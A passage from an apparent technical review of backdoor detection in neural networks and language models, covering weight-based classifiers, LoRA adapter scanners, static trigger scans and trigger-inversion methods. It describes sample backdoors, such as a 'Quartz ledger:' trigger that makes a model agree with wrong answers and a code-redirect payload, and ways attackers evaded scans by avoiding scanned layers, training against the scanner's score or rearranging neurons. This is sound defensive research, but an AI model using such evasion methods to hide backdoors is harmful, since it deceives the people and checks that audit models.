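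The classifier probably failed in round 13 because the test models differed from the training models in their overall distribution and in their triggers. Sorting made almost no difference, with an AUC of 0.53. Summary statistics did better, but the only entry above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion.

Round 18 is harder to interpret because it used larger models and supplied fewer training examples, either of which could have lowered the score. The PDF classifiers in round 12 had two to seven layers and took 135 numbers about each file as input. Round 18 used ResNets with 18 or 34 layers, whose input was network traffic laid out as small images, and it supplied 48 training models instead of 120.

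### Why larger models hide the signal

Spare capacity is the usual explanation for the effect of size. Suppose a trigger sets 10,000 of an output's inputs to 1 each, and an attacker wants it to raise that output by 1. The attacker could change one weight by 1, or 10,000 weights by 0.0001 each. If ordinary fine-tuning moves weights by about 0.001, only the single large change stands out. A network that needs nearly all its weights for its main task has less room to spread the change, so the backdoor has to disturb weights that matter or change a few of them by a lot.

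Reese and colleagues report that detection became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. They caution that other differences between the models could have contributed. Larger models yield more features, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid learning chance patterns in its training set. The models also differed in architecture, and a backdoor may be easier to detect in a ResNet than in a VGG network of similar size. The experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect of spare capacity.

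Huster and colleagues had the same difficulty in round 9, which covered nine combinations of language task and architecture, so each classifier had only about 23 training models. Many of the classifiers did poorly. After NIST released the test set, the researchers added its models to the training data, and the average AUC on the holdout models was 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, detection worked better for the simpler Electra and DistilBERT models than for RoBERTa. This is consistent with the spare-capacity explanation, though the models differ in more than size.

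The researchers suggest that developers could make backdoors easier to spot by using models no larger than their task requires. This may be practical for a malware classifier, but hardly for a general-purpose language model, which isn't built for a single task. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models and significantly worse on large, complex ones.

### Does the defender have enough similar models?

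Every classifier described so far requires the defender to have a labelled population of models similar to the suspect. A company that downloads one model normally has none. It could train many models itself and put backdoors in half of them, but it would have to guess the attacker's architecture, training method and trigger.

Detection can still work when the guess about the trigger is wrong. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks from scratch to classify pictures of clothing, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. Sorted classifiers that had seen only one trigger detected models with the other at AUCs of 0.83 to 1.0. However, this test changed only the trigger, not the architecture, task or training. A wrong guess hurt detection more in Round 13.

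LoRA adapters are a more favourable case because they take little compute to train and the adapter is the weight difference. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three language models. Their detector examines the changes to four matrices in one attention layer, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. It records five statistics for each matrix. Three are the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm and the kurtosis. The other two measure how concentrated the singular values are, using the largest value's share of the total, σ₁/Σσ, and the entropy −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ, where πⱼ is each singular value's share. With 16 equal singular values, the largest value's share is 0.06 and the entropy is 2.8. If only one singular value is nonzero, they are 1 and 0.

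A logistic regression on the resulting 20 numbers correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 backdoored test adapters for each of the three models. This is strong evidence, but only for a narrow population. The test adapters came from new training runs that used the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates as the adapters used to train the classifier. Zero false positives among 50 clean adapters is also compatible with a true false positive rate of almost 6%, which would mean thousands of false alarms on a platform with 100,000 clean adapters. The researchers trained a separate detector for each model family, and the most informative statistic differed between families. They assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector.

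*Z-PEFT* (2026) applies similar measures of concentration to adapters, but splits each matrix into attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. The reasoning is that a backdoor makes localised changes, which an average over the whole matrix could hide.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) directly tests how well such detectors transfer. Lelle put backdoors into adapters for a model that labels prompts as malicious or harmless. On a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a single statistic, the standard deviation of size-adjusted Frobenius norms across an adapter's parts, separated clean from backdoored adapters with an AUC of 1.000. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its AUC was 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. At this size, the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned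 examples did. The fall in AUC is large, although the 0.65 is imprecise because the 7-billion-parameter test had only four clean adapters.

Changing the adapter's rank r caused a different problem. At each of ranks 8, 16 and 32, every backdoored adapter still scored higher on the statistic than every clean one, but the threshold set at rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A defender can easily fix this by calibrating for each rank, since the rank is written in a file that comes with the adapter.

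Changing the model family causes more trouble. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.56, while the mean of the norms, among other statistics, reached 1.000. The test used only six adapters. An uninformative statistic would separate six adapters perfectly, in one direction or the other, at least 10% of the time, and Lelle tried several statistics. Even if the new statistic does detect backdoors, a defender would need labelled Llama adapters to know to use it. Lelle's dynamic detector, which runs the adapter on a set of test phrases, kept the same threshold across all three models.

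NIST similarly warns on the TrojAI leaderboard that the scores apply only to the specific dataset and do not measure a detector's general quality.

Some methods try to avoid using labelled models by comparing the classes within a single suspect model. A team at the University of California, San Diego, examined the final layer of image classifiers, where each output class has its own row of weights. If a trigger sends every kind of image to one target class, that class has to respond to a much wider range of internal features than the others. In networks whose internal features are never negative, positive weights then build up in the target's row. The team adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test to the sums, dividing the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the whole range. Row sums of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.5 give Q = 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, which suggests that the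 last class is the target.

This reasoning applies to triggers that work on any image. Many TrojAI triggers affected only one source class, so the target class had to accept far fewer additional images. The natural variation between rows also depends on the architecture and dataset, and the San Diego team found that a large set of labelled models helped to set the threshold. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) combines a wider set of final-layer indicators, including each class's constant term, and notes that these may vary with the architecture, data and attack. For vision transformers, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) measures how closely the weights of early layers align with each output class, since a backdoor may create a shortcut between them. The score gave no clear sign of a backdoor in a model attacked with the TrojanNN method.

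## Can the changes made by fine-tuning reveal a trigger?

The changes made by fine-tuning can reveal a trigger in small models, provided the attacker has not trained the model to hide them. A static scan published in November 2026 identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors of its main test. It used no labelled backdoored models, which linear weight classifiers require. The defender does need the base model, and examines what fine-tuning changed, which is a narrower question than whether the suspect model looks abnormal.

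### What subtraction removes

Let ΔW be the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights for one matrix of the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that a clean fine-tune's changes were 0.06% to 0.11% of the size of the base weights, so subtracting the base weights removes almost everything. ΔW contains the effects of the ordinary task, the randomness of training and any backdoor.

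The defender can then measure how the difference, ΔW, acts on a particular token. Inside the model a token is a vector x, and a matrix W turns it into Wx. The outputs of the suspect and reference matrices differ by ΔWx, so the length of that vector, ‖ΔWx‖, measures how much fine-tuning changed the matrix's response to the token. Tokens are scored separately, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens needs 50,000 scores per matrix however long the trigger is, and the defender does not have to search through whole phrases.

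### Ranking the vocabulary

Khilar's test models answer questions about capital cities. The user often suggests a wrong answer, and a clean model corrects it. One backdoored model agrees with the user whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", which the tokenizer splits into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The scan is given no information about the phrase, its length or whether a backdoor exists.

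Khilar's scan first needs a vector for each token at each layer. A token's initial vector, its embedding, changes as it passes through the network, so it is a poor guide to what the seventh layer receives. Khilar therefore runs the trusted base model on every token, placed after each of five neutral openings such as "In the year", and records the token's average input to each layer. This takes under 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the results can be reused for every later suspect model. The scan is static because it never runs the suspect model.

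The raw score of token k at one site is

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that read the token there.

A site is either the attention part or the feed-forward part of one layer. The scan covers both parts of five early layers, ten sites in all. Its reference is a clean fine-tune of the same base model.

Ranking tokens by σ does not work. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their raw scores had a correlation of 0.78 across the vocabulary. Some tokens happen to lie along directions that almost any fine-tuning of this base model changes, and they come out on top whether or not there is a backdoor. The remedy is to ask how unusual each token's score is for that token. Khilar takes at least five other clean fine-tunes, which form ten pairs, and computes the same score for the difference within each pair. If μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of token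 k's scores across the pairs, its standardised score is

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Suppose a common token has a raw score of 50 and "ledger" has 12. Across the clean pairs, the common token averages 49 with a standard deviation of 5, so its z is 0.2. "Ledger" averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2, so its z is 4 and it now ranks above the common token.

Finally, the scan takes each token's highest z across all sites, discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and returns the top token. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it returned "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. A defender would still have to guess the rest of the phrase and run the model to confirm it.

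Of the 14 successes, eight were on models built on SmolLM2-360M and six on models built on GPT-2-medium, which has a considerably different internal layout. Khilar counted a success only if the top token was an exact piece of the trigger. The 14 models used only six distinct phrases, since Khilar trained several models on each phrase from different random starts. The SmolLM2 phrases were not used to develop the method, but the GPT-2 phrases had influenced the choice of layers to scan. On three earlier models, the scan found the trigger every time with standardisation and never without it.

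Recovering even one word of the trigger helps block the attack. In six models from the development stage, deleting the recovered token from incoming prompts cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%. In a larger set of models, a further round of clean fine-tuning left the average rate at 99%.

The same scores can also be used simply to flag backdoors, with the threshold set at the highest score from any held-out clean model. This flagged every backdoor in the study, but also two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's changes to a standard size removed both false positives. With only six clean models, however, zero false positives is compatible with an actual false positive rate of almost 40%.

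### Is it the trigger or just a familiar word?

Any fine-tuning teaches a model to respond to the words in its training data, so a high-ranking word may just be one that was common in that data. Khilar guarded against this by training with decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", that share a word with the trigger but come with honest answers. The decoys stop the scan from succeeding just because some prefix was special. But the trigger's words, "Quartz" and "ledger", each appear in three of the six prefixes, while words such as "tally" and "Basalt" appear in only one, so frequency could still explain a high ranking.

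An early experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" gives some idea of how much familiarity contributes. By raw score against the base model, the word "protocol" ranked 18,686th in a generic clean model, 107th in an "honest twin" of the backdoored model, and first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. Familiarity apparently accounts for most of the rise in rank, and the backdoor for the rise from 107th to the top five.

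Petrowitsch and colleagues found the same difficulty in a model about ten times larger, Qwen3.5-4B. One of their methods ranks tokens by how strongly they align with the directions that the fine-tuned matrices learned to respond to. It ranked the trigger first or second when the backdoor's payload did not dominate the training data. But the trigger ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, with only normal answers. The method therefore finds tokens that the model learned to respond to during fine-tuning, but a further check is needed to tell whether a token activates a backdoor.

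They had more success reading the payload, which they looked for in the matrices that write a layer's output. In 11 of 12 settings, the best version of their word lists had a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens. This measures the quality of the list rather than detection, because the researchers knew which word to look for. For one backdoor, refusal words near the top of the list did not count as a discovery because the control model produced them too.

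A readable trace also does not show where the backdoor operates. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack still succeeded on 97% of triggered prompts. Further resets suggested that the early layers carry the behaviour redundantly, since resetting any four neighbouring layers did not remove it. In one model, the attacker's later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the scan still ranked its trigger first. A positive result is therefore evidence of what someone trained the model on, and a defender cannot repair the model by resetting the weights where the scan found the trigger.

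### Attackers who know what the scan reads

Khilar also tried to evade the scan by keeping the backdoor out of most of the scanned layers, but the scan still identified a trigger token in 12 of 14 such models. However, Khilar had chosen the range of layers with this attack in mind, so the result is little evidence of how the scan would perform against attacks its designer did not foresee.

An attacker who kept the backdoor out of the whole range and disguised the untouched layers reduced recovery to 0 of 16. One kind of disguise destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models. The other, which an informed attacker would choose, left the attack success rate at 100% in all eight.

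The other successful attacker trained the model against the scanner's score. Khilar tried this on two triggers at four strengths, and the number of triggers recovered fell from two to zero at every strength. Attack success stayed at 100% and accuracy on ordinary prompts at 88%, the same as without the evasion. Neither attacker needed cryptographic constructions, some of which provably hide a backdoor from anyone who examines the weights.

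The second attack left evidence in all eight models. The trigger still ranked first at some individual site, and it lost that rank only when the scan combined the sites into one answer. Reporting one candidate per site would reveal more, but it would also produce longer lists and an unmeasured number of false alarms. For one of the two triggers, the site where it ranked first was also in a deeper layer than the scan normally reads.

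Khilar tried choosing which layers to scan based on where the suspect model had changed most. Low-effort attacks broke two such rules, and a third survived by a narrow margin that longer training would probably erase. The attacker controls the size of those changes and can use them to steer the scan towards harmless layers. Scanning a fixed range of layers avoids this problem, but then the attacker knows which layers to avoid changing.

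Subtraction pairs weights by position, so it can fail if an attacker rearranges the neurons. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from their own weight-based methods this way. Fine-tuned neurons differ so little from the originals that a defender could probably match them up again before subtracting, at least if the attacker did nothing more to disguise them.

Even without an adaptive attacker, Khilar's result covers a narrow set of backdoors. All the models learned one synthetic task with one payload, the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples, and training left the embeddings unchanged. Apart from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest had 0.5 billion, and Khilar excluded its results from the main count because it had learned the task poorly. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Khilar tried only the raw score, which ranked the trigger's main word between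 370th and 666th.

### Adapters and the problem of size

A LoRA adapter already contains the weight changes from fine-tuning, so the defender doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights. Most adapter scanners classify the adapter as clean or backdoored and do not try to identify a specific word. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, whose classifier made no errors on its test adapters, also checked whether the payload was readable. They took the main direction of change in one matrix of their Llama adapters, listed the 20 tokens it favoured most, and looked for pieces of the payload word "HACKED". When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the first such token ranked about fifth on average. At 3% it ranked about tenth, and at 1% it was usually missing from the list. Their classifier worked at all three rates, so an adapter can have abnormal statistics even when the poisoning rate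 is too low for the payload to be readable.

They also found that late layers separated clean from backdoored adapters much better than early ones, whereas Khilar reads early layers. The two studies measure different things, and a network has to process a trigger before it can produce the payload. Khilar attributes the discrepancy to having trained whole models rather than adapters.

Model size is a more serious obstacle. In Lelle's measurements, the AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion because the shift in the statistic caused by poisoning shrank almost ninefold, while the standard deviation among clean adapters doubled. The shift therefore fell from about four standard deviations to about a quarter of one.

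On the larger model, the best statistic Lelle tried caught only 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the clean ones. The attack was also easier on that model. With 15 poisoned examples, its average success rate was 96%, compared with 31% on the smaller model. A larger model may need less change to its weights to learn the backdoor, which would make the attack easier to carry out and harder to detect.

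Weight scanning could still work at 7 billion parameters despite these figures. The classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combines several statistics, and no one has reported how it performs at that size. Lelle suggests comparing each adapter with several clean ones trained on the same base model from different random starts. Khilar's standardisation does something similar for each token, but it is also untested on models this large.

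### Giving the weight change to a language model

Someone still has to judge the lists of words that a scan produces. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested whether a language model could do this. The test also gave the model a short brief stating what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, which most scanners lack. A company may well have asked its supplier to move its code to a new internal domain, but the same change is suspicious if nobody asked for it.

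Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M to write code that sends web requests. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase makes the code send its request to a host name ending in .invalid instead of .test. A fixed script compares the fine-tuned model with its base and writes a one-page, 80-row summary. Some rows list tokens that lie along the main directions of the weight change. For the others, the script feeds a single token to the last feed-forward block of both models and records which tokens the fine-tuned version newly favours. In one backdoored model, the row for "test" showed "invalid" rising sharply, which had happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes. Bulut calls the script static because no text passes through either model, but it is a borderline case because the script runs one component of the suspect model.

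The language model read the page, the brief and six example tasks, then estimated the probability that the fine-tuning had done something security-relevant that the brief did not cover. Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag.

| Fine-tuned models under review | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| Main backdoor, requests redirected to .invalid | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to .localhost, an ending not used in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
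| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |
| Main backdoor, trained as a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |

In all 40 detections of the main backdoor, the reviewer correctly described the altered host. It identified the payload but not the trigger phrase. Two controls suggest that it was using the evidence rather than guessing. It flagged none of the 47 models when the revealing rows were removed, but flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were removed. It flagged one when the brief permitted the redirect.

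Familiar words caused less trouble here than in the search for triggers. Bulut trained clean models that wrote .invalid as often as the backdoored ones, but only when the task asked for it. The reviewer flagged between 0.6% and 0.9% of these clean models in the two kinds tested. The word appeared on the page the reviewer read in only 2 of 736 cases, so the low rate is due more to the script that produced the page than to the reviewer's judgment.

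It is unclear how much the language model contributed. A short set of rules applied to the same page scored 88.8% in balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on models that should be flagged and models that should not. The language model scored 92.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A smaller open-weight language model flagged none of the 47 backdoored models. In a small repeat with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma, the method flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. Bulut did not test an adaptive attacker.

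Earlier experiments by Bulut show that a backdoored fine-tune is much easier to identify when compared with a matching clean one, which buyers seldom have. A language model that could analyse the weights with its own code was given 17 pairs of fine-tunes, one clean and one backdoored, and picked the backdoored model in every pair. When it judged models one at a time, it flagged 2 of the 17 backdoored ones.

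The strongest competitor was a simple dynamic scan. It ran the base model and the suspect model on the six example tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that were more likely in the suspect model. The same language model read that list and flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Six ordinary prompts were enough because this backdoor slightly changed the model's behaviour even without the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that training can suppress such changes while leaving their weight-based methods largely unaffected, so the weights may still be worth examining when the outputs show no sign of a backdoor.

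### Using the weights to decide what to run

Reading weights is fast enough to apply to a whole platform. Lelle's statistic takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor, so 100,000 adapters would take little more than a day on a single core. Searching for a trigger by running each model takes far longer. A platform could use weight readings to decide which models to search for triggers. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2026, describes a two-stage approach for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

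Lelle's dynamic detector missed six backdoored adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter model when none of its test phrases resembled the trigger, but the static weight statistic caught all six. Lelle flagged an adapter if either test did, so each could catch backdoors the other missed.

A missed backdoor matters more in a selection stage, because the second stage never examines a model that the first one clears. If the first stage used Lelle's best statistic for the 7-billion-parameter model, at the threshold that flagged no clean adapters, it would clear 10 of the 19 backdoored adapters without a trigger search.

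## How does running a classifier expose an unknown trigger?

Every small change to an image shifts a classifier's output slightly, and anyone who has the weights can calculate which changes push the image towards a chosen class. Trigger inversion repeats that calculation until it finds a pattern that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. If the class is the target of a backdoor, the pattern is usually much smaller than for other classes, because the attacker has trained a shortcut into the model. The method needs white-box access and some clean images, but no reference model and, in its basic form, no labelled backdoored models.

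### Neural Cleanse and the smallest mask

The method that later scanners build on dates from 2019. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat each output class in turn as the attacker's possible target. A candidate trigger has two parts: a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1 for how far the pattern covers it. Stamping the trigger on an image x produces

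x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

For a target class t, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, ℓ is the cross-entropy between that prediction and class t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered. The first term is small when stamped images land in class t, and the second is small when the trigger is small. The constant λ sets the balance. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

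At each step, the program runs the model on stamped images, calculates how slightly increasing each mask and pattern value would change the total, and adjusts all the values in the direction that lowers the total. This produces one mask per class.

An outlier test then compares the sizes of the masks. Suppose a model has seven classes and the masks cover 12, 82, 90, 95, 100, 104 and 115 pixels. The median is 95. The distances from the median are 83, 13, 5, 0, 5, 9 and 20, and their median is 9. Multiplying 9 by 1.4826 gives 13.3, an estimate of a bell curve's standard deviation that one extreme value barely affects. The anomaly index of the first class is 83/13.3, or 6.2. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2, so it flags only the first class.

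Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored image classifiers. Four had a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger, and the other two had triggers covering 7%. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions were below 2. The test was less precise at identifying the class the attacker had chosen. In a model that recognises 1,283 faces, it flagged the right class and 23 others.

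The recovered pattern may also differ from the one the attacker planted. In a traffic-sign model, the search found a mask of 14.7 pixels in the same place as the planted 16-pixel square. In one of the face models, the planted trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but the search found a pattern of 311 pixels elsewhere in the image. Even so, such patterns can help repair a model. Wang and colleagues stamped recovered triggers on correctly labelled images and briefly retrained each model on them, which cut the attack success rate to 6.7% or less in all six models.

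### Which class to search next

Neural Cleanse is slow when a model has many classes. The face recognition model with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours to scan, and more complicated models took up to 17 days. Those times are for a scan that assumes the trigger works on images of every class. If the trigger works only on one source class, the scanner has to try every ordered pair of classes, which means 506 pairs for a model with 23 classes.

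*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) divides the time among the candidates instead of finishing them one by one. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing which slot machine to play next without knowing the machines' payouts. Each class or pair of classes is an arm. After a short warm-up on every arm, K-Arm usually continues with the arm with the best score, which depends on its trigger's current size and how fast the trigger has been shrinking. About 30% of the time, it picks an arm at random.

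The random choices matter because the true target class often doesn't have the smallest trigger at first. Shen and colleagues tracked 100 backdoored models from each of TrojAI's first four rounds. The true target had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of them after the warm-up, but in about 90% by the end. A scanner that discarded most classes early, as Wang and colleagues had proposed, would lose many of the targets that start with larger triggers. K-Arm can also drop unpromising arms before the search by checking which classes the model already rates unusually highly on clean images. For models with 1,000 classes, this left about 20 to search.

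Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm takes 62% to 99% less time to scan than Neural Cleanse and ABS, an older scanner that amplifies individual neurons and checks whether this consistently causes the same misclassification. Shen and colleagues' own timings show a smaller saving in the simplest round, where K-Arm took 276 seconds per model, compared with 624 for Neural Cleanse and 543 for ABS. In the second round, the full version of K-Arm took 341 seconds, while Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000.

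### Searching for a word

A search for a trigger in text has no gradient to follow, because words can't change gradually the way a pixel's colour can. PICCOLO and DBS, two methods that Reese and colleagues describe, solve this by using mixtures of words as intermediate steps in the search.

PICCOLO represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and replaces the tokenizer with matrix multiplications that accept such a list. It inserts the unknown word into sample sentences and adjusts the probabilities until the model misclassifies the sentences. It then takes the most likely words and checks whether the model's decision depends unusually strongly on the presence of any of them. It doesn't try to recover the exact trigger because the number of words in it is unknown. Its AUC was around 0.9 on 3,839 text models from three TrojAI rounds, and about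 the same on two attacks with more abstract triggers.

The danger with mixtures is that the search may settle on one that corresponds to no word, such as a blend of 500 words in equal parts. DBS controls this with a number called the temperature, τ. Token i has an adjustable score uᵢ, and its share of the mixture is

wᵢ = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ).

With three tokens scoring 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.2 gives 0.993, 0.007 and almost nothing, which is practically a single token. Starting with a low temperature tends to trap the search on a real but ineffective token. DBS therefore lowers the temperature gradually, so the search moves from mixtures of tokens to a single token.

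Both methods still depend on a classifier's short list of possible answers. A generative language model has no such list, so BAIT, a scanner for those models, looks for the payload instead of the trigger.

### Fifty hours for a ten-minute job

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. SSD, a common design, scores 8,732 boxes per image and reports only a few. A backdoor can make the detector mislabel an object, overlook it, report one that isn't there or move a box, so a scanner has to search over boxes as well as classes. In TrojAI's round 10, several existing scanners needed 50 hours per model on average, but the time limit was 10 minutes.

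*ODSCAN*, by Cheng, Shen and colleagues, narrows the search before it requires too much computation. The scanner first stamps random patches on or near objects and keeps the five most promising pairs of source and target class. For each pair, it briefly pushes all the boxes near the object towards the target class, then concentrates on those that have begun to shift towards it. In round 13 this took 431 seconds per model. On the training models from both object-detection rounds, ODSCAN flagged 95% of the backdoored models and 6% of the clean ones. Four older inversion methods, adapted to object detection, detected between 18% and 35% of the backdoored models.

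### Inversion against weight analysis

The table shows the AUCs that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion on image and text models. The last column repeats the better weight-analysis score from the earlier comparison.

| Round and task | Best inversion team | Weakest inversion team | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: image classification | 0.91 | only one listed | – |
| 2: image classification | 0.91 | 0.71 | – |
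| 3: image classification | 0.92 | 0.65 | – |
| 4: image classification | 0.93 | 0.61 | – |
| 5: sentiment | 0.95 | 0.94 | – |
| 6: sentiment | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| 7: named entities | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| 8: question answering | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| 9: several language tasks | 0.92 | 0.75 | – |
| 10: object detection | 0.96 | only one listed | 0.96 |
| 11: image classification | 0.86 | only one listed | 0.99 |
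| 13: object detection | 0.93 | only one listed | 0.75 |

The best scores are consistent, but they come largely from one group, the researchers at Purdue University and their collaborators who developed K-Arm, PICCOLO, DBS and ODSCAN. A team at Indiana University scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of the image rounds, and its cross-entropy in round 2 was 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 for guessing. Trigger inversion evidently depends heavily on how well it is implemented.

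Inversion and weight analysis tied in round 10. Weight analysis did better in round 11, and inversion did much better in round 13, where the test models differed from the labelled training models. Cheng and colleagues put the best weight analysis in round 13 even lower, at 0.694. The results of rounds 11 and 13 make sense because a weight classifier recognises models that resemble its training set, while inversion tests the suspect model's behaviour. The tie is harder to interpret because Reese and colleagues say the winning entry was a customised ODSCAN, but Cheng and colleagues suspected that it also used a classifier trained on labelled models.

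Reese and colleagues list other scores under trigger inversion that are not clear evidence for the method. The scores of 1.00 in both reinforcement-learning rounds came from measuring how each part of an agent's view affects its decisions, without searching for a trigger. A team at SRI International scored 0.99 on Android malware detectors and 0.71 on network-traffic detectors, but the chapter doesn't describe an inversion method for either.

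### Why clean models have triggers too

A search for a small pattern that changes a classifier's answer can find one even in a clean model. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) downloaded a clean image classifier and found a 25 × 25 patch that made it label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch resembled a junco's eye and beak. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes the same problem in a model trained on small photographs, where Neural Cleanse recovered a "trigger" for the aeroplane class that looked like an aeroplane.

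These are natural triggers, and any classifier that separates similar things may have them. Natural triggers limit how large a trigger a scanner can look for. The planted patches in TrojAI's round 2 covered from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. A lower size limit reduced the false alarms but would exclude the largest planted triggers. Liu's team estimates that up to 40% of the clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones.

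Ex-Ray checks whether a trigger found by another scanner consists of the features that normally distinguish the two classes. One clean model had two classes of blue octagonal signs that differed only in the symbol at the centre. The trigger that ABS found for this pair looked like the second sign's symbol, as one would expect of a natural trigger. A trigger unrelated to either symbol, such as a purple polygon, would be much more suspicious.

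Ex-Ray makes this comparison inside the model. It looks for the smallest set of neurons in one layer that can switch the model's answer between the two classes. Copying their values from images of the second class to images of the first must change the answer to the second class, and copying the other way must change it to the first. These neurons represent the normal difference between the classes. Ex-Ray then repeats the search with images of the first class and the same images stamped with the trigger. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural.

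The copying is necessary because simply comparing activity does not work. A natural trigger should make stamped images resemble the target class internally more than a planted trigger does. But in Liu and colleagues' example, the distance between stamped images and the target class was 0.74 for the natural trigger and 0.59 for a planted one. Most of that distance was unrelated to the features that decide between the classes.

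Across rounds 2 to 4, Ex-Ray removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms. It also increased missed backdoors by up to 30%, since a planted trigger that shares features with the target class can pass as natural. This is a poor trade-off for a buyer who worries more about accepting one backdoored model than about investigating several false alarms.

Shen and colleagues use a simpler check in K-Arm. If two classes are similar, a small patch can usually turn either into the other, whereas a planted trigger works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and prioritizes pairs where only one direction is easy. In rounds 2 to 4, the check raised its AUC from between 0.76 and 0.80 to about 0.9.

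### TrojAI's own study of natural triggers

A Johns Hopkins team tested whether natural triggers had distorted the programme's results. Reese and colleagues report that the team optimised patches against both clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers from round 11. Patches covering 5–15% of the sign most closely matched the planted triggers. They worked about equally well on both kinds of model, except for a group that succeeded more than 80% of the time on backdoored ones. Many patches in this group were rediscoveries of planted triggers. When the search started from a class that had a planted trigger, 73% of the successful patches sent images to the attacker's chosen class.

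After the team excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, the difference between clean and backdoored models largely disappeared. Planted triggers were more reliable than natural ones and worked almost every time. The team concluded that natural triggers had not interfered with the scores.

This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' findings from round 2. The models in round 11 had undergone adversarial training, which means training on deliberately altered images to make them harder to fool, and Reese and colleagues say that natural triggers are common without it. But adversarial training may also cause false alarms. In rounds 4 and 5, the clean models that detectors most often misclassified tended to have had more adversarial training than other clean models. In round 5, half of these often-misclassified models had also been trained on the same one of 11 datasets. The team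 did not establish whether either factor caused the errors.

Some natural triggers are not patches. The Johns Hopkins team also trained a model to classify satellite images by type of facility and found that its error rate on military facilities differed by more than 14 standard errors for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The team tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, but the difference is too large for that to explain it. The hour itself may not be the cause, since pictures taken then could also come from particular regions. A search for a small mask would not find this kind of shortcut.

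### When the trigger is not small and consistent

Trigger inversion assumes that one small change works on many inputs. Each part of that assumption can fail.

The simplest limit on detection is trigger size. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in their traffic-sign model, and the outlier test no longer detected the backdoor once the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, or 19% of the area. The limit depends on how different the classes are. With faces, they could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image. A large square is easy for a person to see, but a style trigger, such as a photo filter, changes every pixel without looking out of place. Shen and colleagues exclude filter triggers from K-Arm's main scope, and TrojAI teams typically found them by other means.

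One response is to look for a compact trigger in the model's internal features instead of in the image's pixels. Reese and colleagues describe one such method, FeatureRE, which detected backdoors with 93% accuracy in tests that included image-style triggers. It still assumes that the trigger affects those features consistently.

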